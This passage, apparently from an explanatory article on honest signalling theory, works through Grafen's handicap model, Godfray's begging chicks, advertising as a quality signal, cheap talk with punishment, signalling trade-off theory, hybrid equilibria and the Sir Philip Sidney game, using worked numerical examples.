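With only two kinds of worker, Spence's employer could set the schooling threshold anywhere within a range. In Grafen's model, quality varies continuously, so every male has another of almost the same quality who might imitate him. Because each male's signal has to prevent that imitation, fixing the worst male's signal level also fixes the level for every other male.

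### Whether it is a model of the handicap principle

Grafen concluded that if a character signals quality, "then it must be a handicap". Penn and Számadó reply that this does not follow from his equations. The slope of the females' rule depends only on w1 and w2, which describe the effects of small changes. If every display a particular male could grow cost him the same extra amount, his total cost would rise but his best display would not change. So the equations restrict marginal cost, the cost of a little more advertising, but not total cost.

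The total becomes positive because of the assumption about the worst male. Grafen justified this assumption by arguing that females make small mistakes, so they would probably treat a tail slightly shorter than any in use like the shortest one. If the worst males had longer tails than they needed, one of them could grow a shorter tail without losing any mates. Selection would therefore shorten their tails until further shortening did harm, for instance by upsetting a bird's balance in flight. The worst male then has no extra signalling cost, and every better male has a positive one.

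In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) trace the positive total costs to two assumptions: that a larger signal always costs more, and that the worst signallers send no signal and incur no cost. They found that without these assumptions, honest signallers may incur no cost or even benefit from the signal itself.

Both assumptions are plausible for a peacock's tail, and Penn and Számadó grant that the one about the worst male may be realistic. Their objection therefore does not rule out the costs in Grafen's example. But those costs come from assumptions about tails, so the model does not show that every honest signal has them.

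The critics also reject Grafen's claim that honest signalling requires waste. He wrote that all males incur higher advertising costs than they need to, but Penn and Számadó object that he never said how high the costs need to be. The male of quality 0.8 in the example reduces his chance of surviving from 0.80 to 0.21 by advertising, but this makes him 17 times fitter than he would be at the minimum level of advertising. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues picture his fitness as the area of a rectangle whose sides are survival and mating success. Advertising too little or too much shrinks that area. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, similarly describe costly signals as roughly balanced investments in mating and survival. Because the two multiply, a male who neglects either one does badly.

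Grafen and his critics largely agree about Zahavi's original survival test. Grafen wrote that advertising "would certainly not spread" if males in his model could not adjust it to their quality, and he did not count the survival test as signalling. He believed that Zahavi had, from the start, mainly meant the adjustable display of the 1977 letter, which Grafen's model supports. He saw signs of this in both early papers and in the stories Zahavi told in his talks.

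Grafen had two further reasons for keeping the word "handicap". First, the signal would stop working if it cost nothing, or if it cost good and bad males the same, so he thought it fair to say that males signal in this way because it is costly. Second, his argument can be made without mathematics. Receivers believe the signal and signallers would like to exaggerate, so only a cost can be stopping them. He considered this to be Zahavi's own reasoning.

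Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "because". Both sides accept that an ornament in Grafen's model is honest because a worse male would lose by growing it. Grafen was entitled to say that honesty would collapse without costs, although, as his critics point out, the cost to an honest male is not what deters the others. Part of the disagreement is substantive, since Grafen also claimed that every signal of quality is costly to those who send it honestly, which is false as a general rule. Hurd thinks it debatable whether a cost that deters cheats, but that nobody bears, should count as a handicap. He considers it more useful to ask how closely such a model matches the signals that animals use.

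## Signals that benefit high-quality signallers more

In Spence's job market, schooling that cost every worker the same could not separate able workers from the rest, because the higher wage was also worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that able workers stay in the better job twice as long, so that getting it is worth 2 to them and 1 to everyone else. A course that costs every worker 1.5 will then attract only the able ones. This is called a differential benefit, because being believed is worth more to one type than to another even though the signal costs everyone the same.

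Grafen's condition allows for signals that benefit high-quality males more. A better male may need a smaller improvement in females' opinion of him to offset the loss from advertising more, either because he loses less or because he gains more from a better opinion.

### Begging chicks

The standard biological example is a nestling begging for food. Its parent can't see exactly how hungry it is, and the chick has a reason to exaggerate. Whatever it eats is food that the parent can't use to raise other young. The parent is equally related to all its young, but a chick is only half as related to a full sibling as it is to itself. Selection therefore favours chicks that take more food than is best for the parent to give.

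In 1991 the biologist Charles Godfray published a model in which begging can be honest despite this conflict. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* calls it the most influential model of its kind. Louder begging costs more, but *One problem, too many solutions* identifies as a key assumption that this cost does not depend on the chick's condition. Only the value of the food does. A simple version of the chick's fitness function is:

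W = b(n, y) − kx − r g(y)

Here n is the chick's need, y is the food it gets, and b is the benefit of that food to the chick. The chick begs at level x, and each unit of begging costs it k. Feeding the chick reduces the parent's success with other young by g(y), which the chick weights by r, its relatedness to them. For full siblings, r is one half.

A chick gains from begging slightly more if the value of the extra food, minus the discounted harm to its siblings, is greater than k. Begging is honest if an extra mouthful is worth more to a needier chick. A smaller increase in food then makes the same extra begging worthwhile for that chick, as Grafen's condition requires. The "high" type here is the neediest chick, which may well be the weakest in the nest.

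For example, let b = 2n√y and g(y) = y. The parent does best to give a chick n² units of food, which is 1, 4 or 9 units for needs of 1, 2 or 3. Each chick would do best with four times as much. If begging did a chick no harm, one with a need of 1 would therefore beg like one with a need of 2. Suppose instead that a chick must beg hard enough to lose 1.5 to get 4 units, and hard enough to lose 4 to get 9 units. The table shows W for each chick.

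| Chick's need | No begging, 1 unit of food | Begging that costs 1.5, 4 units | Begging that costs 4, 9 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.5** | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | **4.5** | 3.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 | **9.5** |

Each chick does best with the begging that matches its need, although any given level of begging costs all three the same. (The figures are changes from being unfed, so they do not mean that hungry chicks are better off overall.)

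These begging costs follow from a result by the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, which *One problem, too many solutions* recounts. In Godfray's model, an honest chick's begging cost is proportional to what the parent loses by feeding it, and the proportion depends only on relatedness. In the example, the cost is half of the parent's extra loss. If the other young were half-siblings, it would have to be three quarters, or 2.25 for 4 units of food, because the chick would have more reason to exaggerate. The chick's hunger affects the cost only by affecting how much food the parent gives.

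The model assumes that the parent decides who eats. *Role of begging and sibling competition* (Rodríguez Gironés et al., 2001) describes an alternative in which the parent uses begging only to decide how much food to bring. The chicks' relative efforts then determine how they share it, even if another division would be better for the parent. Begging therefore wins food directly as well as informing the parent.

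In species whose parents let the neediest chicks starve, chicks in better condition beg more than needier ones. This may be because a chick that will probably die anyway benefits less from food.

### When survival and mating multiply

Godfray's function adds and subtracts its terms, which is reasonable if begging and food both affect the same thing, such as a chick's growth. But a peacock's fitness is its chance of survival multiplied by its mating success, because being attractive doesn't benefit a peacock that dies before it can mate.

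The biologist Thomas Getty thought this undermined the usual account of honest signals. *Handicap Signaling* (Getty, 1998) argues that honest signalling requires better signallers to have lower marginal costs only if the signal's effects on survival and reproduction are additive. More generally, it requires that a little more advertising raise a better signaller's fitness by more than a worse signaller's, counting both costs and benefits.

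Suppose a strong male has a 0.9 chance of surviving without an ornament and a weak male has a 0.3 chance. The ornament lowers these chances to 0.7 and 0.15. A male who survives gets three mates if he has the ornament and two if he doesn't, and he has one offspring with each mate.

| | Strong male | Weak male |
|---|---|---|
| Survival lost | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Offspring without the ornament | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 |
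| Offspring with the ornament | 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 |
| Net change if fitness multiplies | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Net change if the ornament instead adds 0.18 to any male's fitness | −0.02 | +0.03 |

The strong male loses more survival than the weak male, yet only the strong male's overall fitness rises with the ornament. If fitness were additive and the losses were the same, a fixed bonus of 0.18 would exceed the weak male's loss but not the strong male's, so only the weak male would grow the ornament. No fixed bonus could make only the strong male display, because any bonus that exceeded his loss would also exceed the weak male's smaller loss.

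Getty wrote in 2006 that better signallers must be "more efficient at converting signals into fitness", as quoted in *What is the necessary criterion for the maintenance of signaling honesty*, a question on Biology Stack Exchange. Efficiency here means the net return on a small increase in signal, so better signallers can be more efficient even if their marginal costs are higher. The question contrasts this with a 2014 paper in which Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry still gave as the key prediction that a signal of a given size costs low-quality individuals more.

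Part of this disagreement disappears if the loss is measured as a proportion, as in Grafen's worked example. There, the strong male loses 22% of his chance of surviving and the weak male loses half, while both would increase their matings by 50%. Whenever fitness is survival multiplied by matings, and matings depend only on what females believe, Grafen's condition requires a better male to lose a smaller fraction of his survival. Getty's criticism is therefore decisive against the loose claim that better males lose less, but much weaker against Grafen's ratio.

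It is less obvious why real animals should meet either criterion. Fromhage and Henshaw consider Getty's version so abstract that honest signalling could seem to require a coincidence. They argue that multiplying mating success by survival itself makes honesty likely. In one of their examples, a male divides a stock of resources between display and survival. If he puts u into display, his mating success is 1.5u − 0.7u², and his survival score is what remains of the stock.

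If fitness were the sum of survival and mating success, every male with enough resources would put about 0.36 units into display and the rest into survival, so display would not reveal how much he had. If fitness is the product, a male with 1 unit of resources does best to put 0.43 units into display, and a male with 2 units does best to put in 0.69. The richer male already has good survival prospects, so each extra mating is worth more to him, and a further unit of survival makes a smaller proportional difference.

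A male with plenty of resources may do best to spend less on display than a poorer one, but Fromhage and Henshaw show that this happens only if extra resources improve survival at a steeply increasing rate. With constant or diminishing returns on survival, the better male in their model displays more.

Getty also described how experiments should test whether signalling is honest. Fitness can be plotted as height on a map with quality along one side and advertising along the other. If signalling is honest, the best level of advertising for each quality forms a diagonal ridge that rises towards high quality. Experimenters should check that differing trade-offs place signallers of different quality along such a ridge. Finding that a larger tail reduces survival more for high-quality males would not show that the tail is dishonest, unless the experimenters also measured what those males gained.

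He added that this test concerns only the signallers. Females must reward larger displays with more matings, but their response need not be the best one for themselves. For example, they might overvalue bright colours because of a sensory bias, and males' displays could still reflect their quality. Grafen's equilibrium also requires that females be unable to do better by responding differently.

### The sports-handicap metaphor

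Getty went further in *Sexually selected signals are not similar to sports handicaps* (2006), arguing that sexual signalling does not resemble a sports handicap. Getty accepts that some signalling systems with additive costs and benefits have solutions that do. The two appear similar because officials in a handicap race make better horses carry more weight to even out the contest, and better peacocks also carry larger tails.

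Grafen's worked example only partly resembles a handicapped horse race. The best and worst males survive about equally often, much as well-handicapped horses might finish together. But fitness matters more than survival here, and the best male has about 68 times the fitness of the worst. Also, unlike a racehorse's handicap, his tail was not imposed on him to hold him back.

Getty also thought the metaphor was a poor guide to research. He thought it was time "to usher the handicap principle off to an honourable retirement", and he wanted biologists to study ornaments with the same tools they use for other traits that evolve together.

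### Whether cost alone enforces honesty

Grafen wrote that "only costs enforce honesty" and that a signal must cost a better male less. Godfray's chicks are a counterexample to the second claim, because begging costs every chick the same amount. Even Grafen's example relies heavily on better males benefiting more. At advertising level 2.7, a male of quality 0.8 gains about 42 times as much as one of quality 0.2 from the same rise in the females' opinion, because he is about 42 times as likely to survive.

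The first claim is partly right, since begging in the chick example would stop being honest if it had no cost. But Számadó and colleagues point out that these models need marginal benefits as much as marginal costs, so the name "costly signalling" is as misleading as "beneficial signalling" would be.

Penn and Számadó place differential costs and differential benefits at two ends of a continuum, but in some models the two are interchangeable. For example, if we ignore siblings and assume that an amount of food y is worth nB(y) to a chick of need n, the chick chooses its level of begging x to maximise nB(y) − kx, where k is the cost per unit of begging. Dividing by n gives B(y) − (k/n)x, which leads to the same choices. In this rescaled version, food is worth the same to every chick, and begging costs needier chicks less.

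The two mechanisms produce the same choices, but they still differ in nature. A biologist who measured how begging affects growth could still find that it harms every chick equally. Some authors have called differential-benefit models "general handicaps", but Penn and Számadó reject the label because it suggests that the burden is what separates high-quality signallers from low-quality ones.

### Advertising as burned money

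A close counterpart in economics is advertising that tells buyers almost nothing about a product. Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that such advertising can still be informative when people learn a product's quality only by using it. Buyers of a good product come back, so its maker has more to gain from persuading them to try it once.

Suppose 100,000 people will try a new drink if they believe it is good, and the maker earns $1 on each bottle. Each person buys five bottles if the drink is good but only one if it is bad, so the maker earns $500,000 or $100,000. After paying for a $200,000 advertising campaign, the maker of a good drink is $300,000 ahead, while the maker of a bad one has lost $100,000. Buyers can then reasonably take the campaign as evidence of quality, whatever the advertisements contain. Any sum between $100,000 and $500,000 would work, and the maker could even burn the money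 as long as potential buyers knew about it.

The campaign costs both makers the same, so its credibility depends entirely on what each expects to earn afterwards. If nobody ever bought a second bottle, both would earn $100,000 from being believed, and buyers could not use any campaign to tell them apart. An AI company's safety spending raises the same question of whether trust is worth more to a careful company than to a careless one.

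Repeat custom may not be enough to make advertising a reliable sign of quality either. In 1978 Richard Schmalensee pointed out that bad products are often cheaper to make. If the maker of the bad drink earns $6 a bottle, its first sales alone bring in $600,000, and it can spend more on advertising than the maker of the good drink. Heavy advertising would then be a reason to avoid the product.

In a formal 1986 model by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, a firm chooses both its advertising and its price. Like advertising, a price that sacrifices early profit can signal quality, because a firm whose customers will return has more chance to earn the money back. The maker of a good product looks for the cheapest combination of price and advertising that the maker of a bad one would not copy, so it has no reason to spend money on advertising as a signal if its price can separate it from the bad firm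 at lower cost.

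## The cost an honest signaller pays and the cost a cheat would pay

The maker of a good drink looks for the least costly signal that the maker of a bad one would not copy. To see how low that cost can be, suppose there are two types of signaller, and that being believed is worth 10 to both. The table shows four signals and what each type would gain by sending each one to a receiver who believes it. A cost of −2 means the signal earns its sender 2, whatever the receiver does.

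| Cost to a high type | Cost to a low type | High type's net gain | Low type's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | High types only |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | High types only |
| −2 | 12 | 12 | −2 | High types only |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Both |

A signal that costs low types 12 is honest, because a low type would gain only 10 by sending it. This holds whether the signal costs high types 4, costs them nothing or earns them a profit. The signal that costs everyone 8 costs high types the most, but low types would send it too, so a receiver would learn nothing from it.

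The equilibrium cost is what honest signallers pay when the system is stable. The cost of cheating is what a signaller would pay if it sent a false signal. In a fully honest system nobody pays the cost of cheating, so an observer cannot find it by adding up what signallers spend. An AI developer's safety budget, for example, shows what that developer paid, but a government deciding whether to trust the developer also needs to know what a careless one would have had to pay to look the same.

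A signal may cost a cheat more than an honest signaller, or it may cost both the same. A warranty, for instance, costs a firm little if its products rarely break and much more if they often do. In Godfray's model, the same amount of begging costs every chick the same, whether or not the chick is exaggerating its need.

### Threats that cost nothing to make

In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist modelled two animals that want the same thing and can each make one of two displays before deciding whether to fight. Neither display costs anything. In the honest equilibrium, strong animals make one display and weak animals make the other. A weak animal gives way to a strong one, and two animals that make the same display fight.

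Suppose animals compete for food worth 10, and half of all rivals are strong. Evenly matched animals each win half of their fights, and each fight costs both of them 1. An honest weak animal averages 4 against weak rivals and gets nothing against strong ones, so it averages 2 overall. If it bluffs by making the strong display, weak rivals give way and it gets 10, but strong rivals fight it and win. If losing such a fight costs it 8, it averages 1 by bluffing and does better to be honest, but if losing costs it 4, it averages 3 and does better to bluff.

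A weak animal also does better by bluffing if strong rivals are rare. When only one rival in five is strong, and losing to one still subtracts 8, a bluffer averages 6.4 and an honest weak animal averages 3.2.

Számadó and colleagues list this model among those in which punishment, or some other hazard of dealing with others, keeps signals honest. A bluffer gets hurt because the strong animals fight rivals that claim to be strong. They fight to get the food, though, and not to enforce honesty.

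Peter Hurd in 1995 and Szabolcs Számadó in 1999 studied simple games with two types of signaller and a choice of two signals. They found that an honest signal can cost high types nothing if low types would lose by sending it. *Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, quotes Számadó's condition that the signal must cost low types more "in relation to the whole benefit of the interaction", though not necessarily more in absolute terms. A smaller cost can therefore deter a low type that would gain less from being believed.

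### From two types to many

Cost-free signals still seemed possible only in games with a few types. In Grafen's model, the cost of distinguishing each male from the one slightly worse than him adds up from the worst male to the best.

In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed that the cost to an honest signaller can be arbitrarily small. In their simplest case, a signal is free if it claims no more than the signaller's true quality and lethal if it claims more. Every signaller then signals its true quality at no cost. They didn't expect to find such a signal in nature, but they proved that a smooth cost function can have nearly the same effect.

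In an honest equilibrium, exaggerating slightly must cost a signaller at least as much as the signaller gains from it. This determines how steeply the cost must rise at the signaller's true quality, but not how steeply it rises at lower levels. The total an honest signaller pays is the sum of the rises up to its true quality, so the total is tiny if the cost stays almost flat until just before that point and then turns sharply upwards.

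For example, let quality run from 0 to 1, and let being taken for quality p be worth 10p to any signaller. Suppose that claiming quality p costs a signaller of quality q

(10q/k) × (p/q)^k

where k is a number above 1 that controls how suddenly the cost rises. At p = q, the cost rises at a rate of 10 whatever k is, which exactly matches the benefit of claiming more. Each signaller therefore does best to claim its true quality. The table shows the figures for a signaller of quality 0.5 who considers claiming 0.55, which would bring an extra benefit of 0.5.

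| k | Cost of honestly claiming 0.5 | Extra cost of claiming 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 689 |

Honest signallers pay least when exaggeration is punished most abruptly. Lachmann and his colleagues rebuilt Grafen's and Godfray's signalling games with abrupt penalties for exaggeration and found honest equilibria in which signallers pay almost nothing.

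They concluded that the substantial costs in the original games arose because those games restricted the cost function. Grafen used the formula q^a for survival, and Godfray made begging equally costly for hungry and full chicks. Such restrictions can be realistic. If begging is costly mainly because predators hear it, it may be as dangerous for a full chick as for a hungry one, and honest chicks will then bear a substantial cost.

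So theory alone does not determine whether an honest signal will be costly. Lachmann and colleagues concluded that measuring signallers' costs at equilibrium is a poor test of the theory, since it allows almost any cost, including zero. Like Grafen, they thought that biologists might need to alter animals' signals instead.

### Lies that are cheap to tell

Human language is hard to explain if honest signals must burden the signaller. Saying something false takes no more effort than saying something true, yet people rely on one another's statements even when their interests conflict.

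Lachmann and his co-authors compared peacocks with sparrows. A male sparrow's black bib takes very little to grow but indicates how well he fights. A rival that doubts the signal can come closer or start a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their ability. A peahen cannot check a male's genes when she chooses him or punish him later if her chicks are weak. The researchers therefore predict low-cost signals where the parties' interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

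People can often verify a claim eventually. Suppose a dealer is selling a used car that does 20 miles per gallon. If he says it does 30, the buyer may sue him, hit him or ruin his reputation. If he says it does 10, that is equally false, but the buyer has no reason to be angry. The dealer's expected penalty is therefore flat for claims up to the true mileage and rises steeply for claims above it, so he risks little by being honest.

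Punishment also allows speakers to combine words freely. The paper describes an imaginary language with three words for food (goat, rabbit and apple) and three numbers, in which a man asks a relative for what his family needs. If honesty depended on the cost of uttering each word, "two" would have to cost enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two. That cost would then be too high for anyone asking for two apples. Listeners who punish a lie can fit the penalty to the whole sentence, so each word can cost little to say.

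Punishment works less well when listeners make mistakes. Suppose that a lie brings in 10 and that listeners catch one lie in four. The penalty has to exceed 40 to outweigh the gain, and a penalty of 48 means that liars lose 12 per lie on average. If listeners also wrongly punish one honest speaker in twenty, honest speakers lose 2.4 on average. If they wrongly punish one in four, honest and dishonest speakers face the same average penalty, and increasing it cannot discourage lying more than honesty. Lachmann and his co-authors make the same point about sparrows, which would have costly fights if they often misread one another's bibs, even if every bib were honest. They therefore expect selection to favour clear signals.

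Punishment may be more durable than a production cost in one respect. Selection favours animals that produce the same signal more efficiently, and this can gradually undermine a signal that is honest because it is hard to make. A signaller cannot reduce a penalty that receivers impose, and receivers have little reason to reduce it themselves.

However, punishing a liar can be dangerous or costly, and the benefits may go mostly to others. The paper acknowledges that a full account would have to explain why anyone does it. One answer is that punishers can benefit directly, as Enquist's strong animals do when they gain food from the fights that deter bluffers. Another is that receivers can stop listening. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) found that low-cost signals can evolve between parties with conflicting interests if they interact repeatedly.

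Suppose that a signaller is a high type in 30% of its encounters, gains 10 each time a receiver believes it, and loses all credibility after one lie. Sending the signal takes no resources. Lying when it is a low type gains the signaller 10 now but loses it an average of 3 in every later encounter. If each encounter has a probability w of being followed by another, the expected number of later encounters is w/(1 − w). Honesty is the better strategy if 3w/(1 − w) is more than 10, which means w must be above about 77%. The calculation assumes that receivers detect every lie.

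Lachmann and his co-authors still expect people to use costly signals when they deal with each other only once, when nobody can check a claim, and when someone would gain more from a lie than they would lose from any likely punishment.

### Trade-offs in place of costs

Számadó and colleagues took the argument further in 2023 by working out every cost function that would support an honest equilibrium. In their model, a receiver has a resource to share, such as food. If it knew the signaller's quality q, it would give an amount ẑ, but the signaller would prefer more. They asked what must be added to the signaller's benefit B(z) from receiving an amount z to make ẑ the best amount for the signaller as well. When costs and benefits add up, the answer near ẑ is

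T(q, z) = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

The term with B′(ẑ), the extra benefit per extra unit of the resource, cancels what the signaller would gain by getting slightly more. The squared term, with ε above zero, makes the signaller worse off for any departure from ẑ. D(q) is the cost or benefit of the signal to an honest signaller of quality q, and it can be any function of q. The paper's examples include zero, a positive amount, a negative amount and a wave that rises and falls with quality. Because there are infinitely many choices of D, there are infinitely many honest equilibria. D can also be chosen freely when survival and mating success are multiplied together, although it then affects the other terms too.

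As in Grafen's model, an amount that is the same for every signal doesn't affect which signal is best. This also shows that the "cost" of a signal depends on what one compares it with. Chisausky and his co-authors give the example of male barn swallows, which have long tail streamers. Streamers of moderate length help a male to fly, and the best length for flying is greater for better males. Males grow them longer than that because females use them to choose mates. A male's streamers may therefore be a benefit compared with having none, but a cost compared with the best length for flying.

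If costs and benefits change smoothly, there is always some cost of this latter kind, though it can be too small to measure. A male who attracts more mates by growing a longer tail will grow it at least slightly past the length that costs him least.

The 2023 paper also describes some limits of such models. The formula doesn't give the signal's strength, and in some solutions two different qualities produce the same signal, so receivers can't tell them apart.

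In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues built on this result to develop a broader account called signalling trade-off theory. Two quantities trade off when increasing one reduces the other. Neither has to be a cost in the ordinary sense, since survival and mating success are both benefits and can still trade off. According to the theory, signals are honest when signallers in different condition face different trade-offs, regardless of the cost to honest signallers. Számadó and colleagues insist that this is not "merely a semantic quibble".

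Zahavi's principle predicts that a signal will be honest if it costs high and low types 8 each, but not if it gives high types 2 and costs low types 12. The newer trade-off theory predicts the reverse. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes a laboratory game that supported the newer theory.

A case that separates the new theory from a careful statement of the old one is much harder to find. In *The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry take costly signalling theory to predict that dishonest signals are too costly to fake, and they apply this even to honest signals that cost their senders very little. On this reading, a low type stays silent because it would pay 12 to gain 10, whereas in trade-off theory the reason is that giving up 12 for 10 is a bad trade. István Zachar, one of the new theory's authors, comes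 close to the older wording in a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. He says the real question is what it would cost someone to fake the signal, measured by what else they could have done, which economists call an opportunity cost.

The theory's predictions about deception don't distinguish between the two either. It predicts that an animal close to death will exaggerate, because it has little future left to lose, and that an edible butterfly will copy a toxic one's wing pattern if both can produce it on the same terms. Anyone who looks at the cost of faking would predict the same, because a dying animal's cost of cheating has fallen and the edible butterfly's cost is no higher than the toxic one's.

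According to the theory, high-quality signallers also have a better exchange rate, meaning that the same investment increases their fitness more. Chisausky and his co-authors offer a counterexample to similar claims by earlier writers. A very hungry chick may gain more from food but also find begging more exhausting because it is weak. With the formulas they chose, the best level of begging is about 5.7 for the hungrier chick and 2.6 for the less hungry one, so begging is honest. Yet at any level of begging, the hungrier chick gets less benefit per unit of cost. At 5.7, it gets about 1.1 units of benefit for each unit of cost, while the other chick would get 2.1. The claim about exchange rates therefore holds only for small increases. Between 2.6 and 5.7, begging slightly more benefits the hungrier chick and harms the other.

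Chisausky and colleagues agree that the handicap principle is false as a general rule, but they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, which is that signals can be honest because they cost low types more, in a system where honest signallers also bear a substantial cost. They regard the size of that cost to honest signallers as a matter of degree. They see no good reason to treat punishment as a different kind of mechanism, because a penalty from other animals enters the calculation in the same way as the effort of growing an ornament. Penn and Számadó do not count punishment as a handicap.

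The remaining dispute is mostly about names. The new name has a practical advantage, because "costly signalling" has encouraged biologists to measure the energy that honest animals spend, and that measurement cannot show what keeps them honest. But biologists who already measure the cost of faking a signal and compare it with the benefit need to change little in their methods.

### When cheating is too cheap

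Now suppose a false signal costs a low type only 6, while being believed is still worth 10. Every low type would send the signal if receivers always believed it, and nobody would send it if they never did. The stable outcome is a hybrid equilibrium, in which some low types cheat and receivers believe only some of the signals.

A low type is willing to mix honesty and cheating only if it expects the same payoff from each. Receivers must therefore believe the signal 60% of the time, so that a cheat's average gain of 6 equals its cost of 6. Receivers, likewise, are willing to mix belief and disbelief only if they expect the same payoff from each. Suppose that 30% of signallers are high types and that a receiver trusts a signal only if it is at least as likely to come from a high type as from a low type. Out of every 100 signallers, all 30 high types signal, so 30 of the 70 low types, or three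 sevenths, must cheat to make the odds even. High types are willing to signal as long as it costs them less than 6.

The signal is still informative, because it raises the chance that its sender is a high type from 30% to 50%, and only low types stay silent. But receivers do no better on average than if they trusted nobody, because trusting and refusing are equally good for them after a signal. Low types do no better than if they stayed silent. The high types get all the benefit, and even they would do better if receivers always believed them.

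If the cost of a false signal rises from 6 to 9, receivers believe the signal 90% of the time, but the share of low types who cheat stays at three sevenths. If fewer cheated, receivers would believe every signal, and cheating would become worthwhile again. Cheating stops only when its cost reaches 10. At lower costs, the share who cheat falls to one in seven if receivers become more demanding and need to be 75% sure before they trust a signaller.

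In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Wagner studied how Spence's job market might develop over time and found that full separation was unlikely to emerge, while partly informative mixtures were important. In 2013 Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed that such mixtures, called hybrid equilibria, are common to several signalling games in which the parties' interests partly conflict. Hybrid equilibria may explain signals that are fairly reliable but whose costs seem too low to make them fully honest.

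Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, used simulations to compare how often full honesty and a hybrid equilibrium evolve. They generated 1,000 random versions of a simple game in which a child may signal need to a parent, all with a signal costly enough for full honesty, and started each version from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting population became honest. In another 1,000 versions, where the signal cost too little for full honesty, a hybrid equilibrium evolved significantly more often than full honesty had in the first set. It was most likely when the cost was fairly low but not close to zero. In the example above, if a false signal cost only 1, receivers would believe it only 10% of the time, which is close to no communication.

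Kane and Zollman then gave the child a choice between a high-cost signal and a low-cost one, and partial honesty still evolved far more often than full honesty. These results don't show how common hybrid equilibria are in nature, because they come from random numbers, not a sample of real animals. The game also gives a signal the same cost whether it is true or false, so it leaves out signals that cost honest senders little and cheats a lot. Kane and Zollman say their results don't rule these out.

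Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2024), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, suggest that changes in honesty and trust over time could help biologists detect hybrid equilibria in natural populations. When most signals are honest, receivers become more trusting, which gives cheats an advantage. As cheats spread, receivers become warier, and cheating declines again. In the basic model, a population that starts away from the equilibrium can circle around it indefinitely.

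## The Sir Philip Sidney game and signalling that leaves both sides worse off

An honest, stable signal can still leave both sides worse off than they would be without it. The standard model of this problem is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith published in 1991 as a version of the handicap principle that requires no calculus.

Sidney, an English poet, lay wounded after the battle of Zutphen in 1586. According to the story, he handed his water bottle to a wounded comrade, saying "Thy necessity is yet greater than mine." In Web of Stories' *My explanation of the Sir Philip Sidney game*, Maynard Smith asks whether the other soldier could honestly signal that he was dying and not just thirsty. Natural selection would not favour giving the water to a stranger, so Maynard Smith made the soldier Sidney's brother.

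### How the game works

The donor has one resource, which he can keep or give to the signaller. Whoever consumes it has a fitness of 1, and a donor who gives it away has 1 − d. The signaller is needy with probability m and otherwise healthy, and only he knows which. Going without the resource reduces his fitness by a if he is needy and by a smaller amount, b, if he is healthy. Before the donor decides, the signaller can send a signal, which reduces his own fitness by c whether or not the donor gives him the resource.

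Selection favours strategies that increase a player's inclusive fitness, which is his own fitness plus k times the other player's. Between relatives, k is their relatedness, one half for full brothers. The same model can describe a mated pair, because each mate's fitness depends partly on the other's survival.

Honest signalling is an equilibrium if four conditions hold:

- A needy signaller gains by signalling. He avoids losing a, but he pays c and also loses kd because his brother is worse off, so a > c + kd.
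- A healthy signaller gains by staying silent, so c + kd > b.
- The donor gains by giving to a needy brother. This costs him d and is worth ka to him, so a > d/k.
- The donor gains by refusing a healthy brother, so d/k > b.

The smallest handicap that makes a signal believable is therefore b − kd, which is what a healthy signaller would gain by lying. If b is less than kd, a healthy signaller would lose more through his brother's sacrifice than he gained from the resource, so even a request with no handicap is honest. Maynard Smith recalls that he had not thought of this possibility until it emerged from the model.

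### A stable signal that is not worth its price

Suppose k = 0.5, d = 0.2, a = 0.9, b = 0.35 and m = 0.5. Honest signalling is then stable at any signal cost between 0.25 and 0.8. The table shows each brother's inclusive fitness when the signal costs 0.25 and when nobody signals.

| Outcome | Signaller, if needy | Signaller, if healthy | Signaller's average | Donor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
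| Honest signalling | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| No signals, donor always gives | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| No signals, donor never gives | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.875 | 1.19 |

If nobody signals, the donor does best by giving every time, so the signaller has no reason to signal. This is also an equilibrium, and both brothers do better in it than with honest signalling. In *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997), Bergstrom and Lachmann proved that such cases exist and worked out when they arise.

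The information lets the donor keep the resource when his brother is healthy, which is worth 0.025 to him each time, or 0.0125 on average, since half of all signallers are healthy. But a needy brother now loses 0.25 by signalling, and because the donor has a stake in him, the donor loses 0.0625 on average. The signaller is worse off in both conditions, because he has to signal when needy and goes without the resource when healthy.

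The signal's cost exceeds the value of its information because the two depend on different things. The signal has to cost as much as a healthy signaller would gain by lying, however many healthy signallers there are. The information's value depends on how often it changes what the donor does, which depends on how common need is. In the next table, only the share of needy signallers varies, and the signal always costs 0.25.

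| Share needy | What the donor does without signals | Signaller without signals | Signaller with signals | Donor without signals | Donor with signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never gives | 1.12 | 1.15 | 1.311 | 1.318 |
| 12% | Always gives | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.300 | 1.307 |
| 50% | Always gives | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.300 | 1.250 |
| 90% | Always gives | 1.40 | 1.15 | 1.300 | 1.190 |

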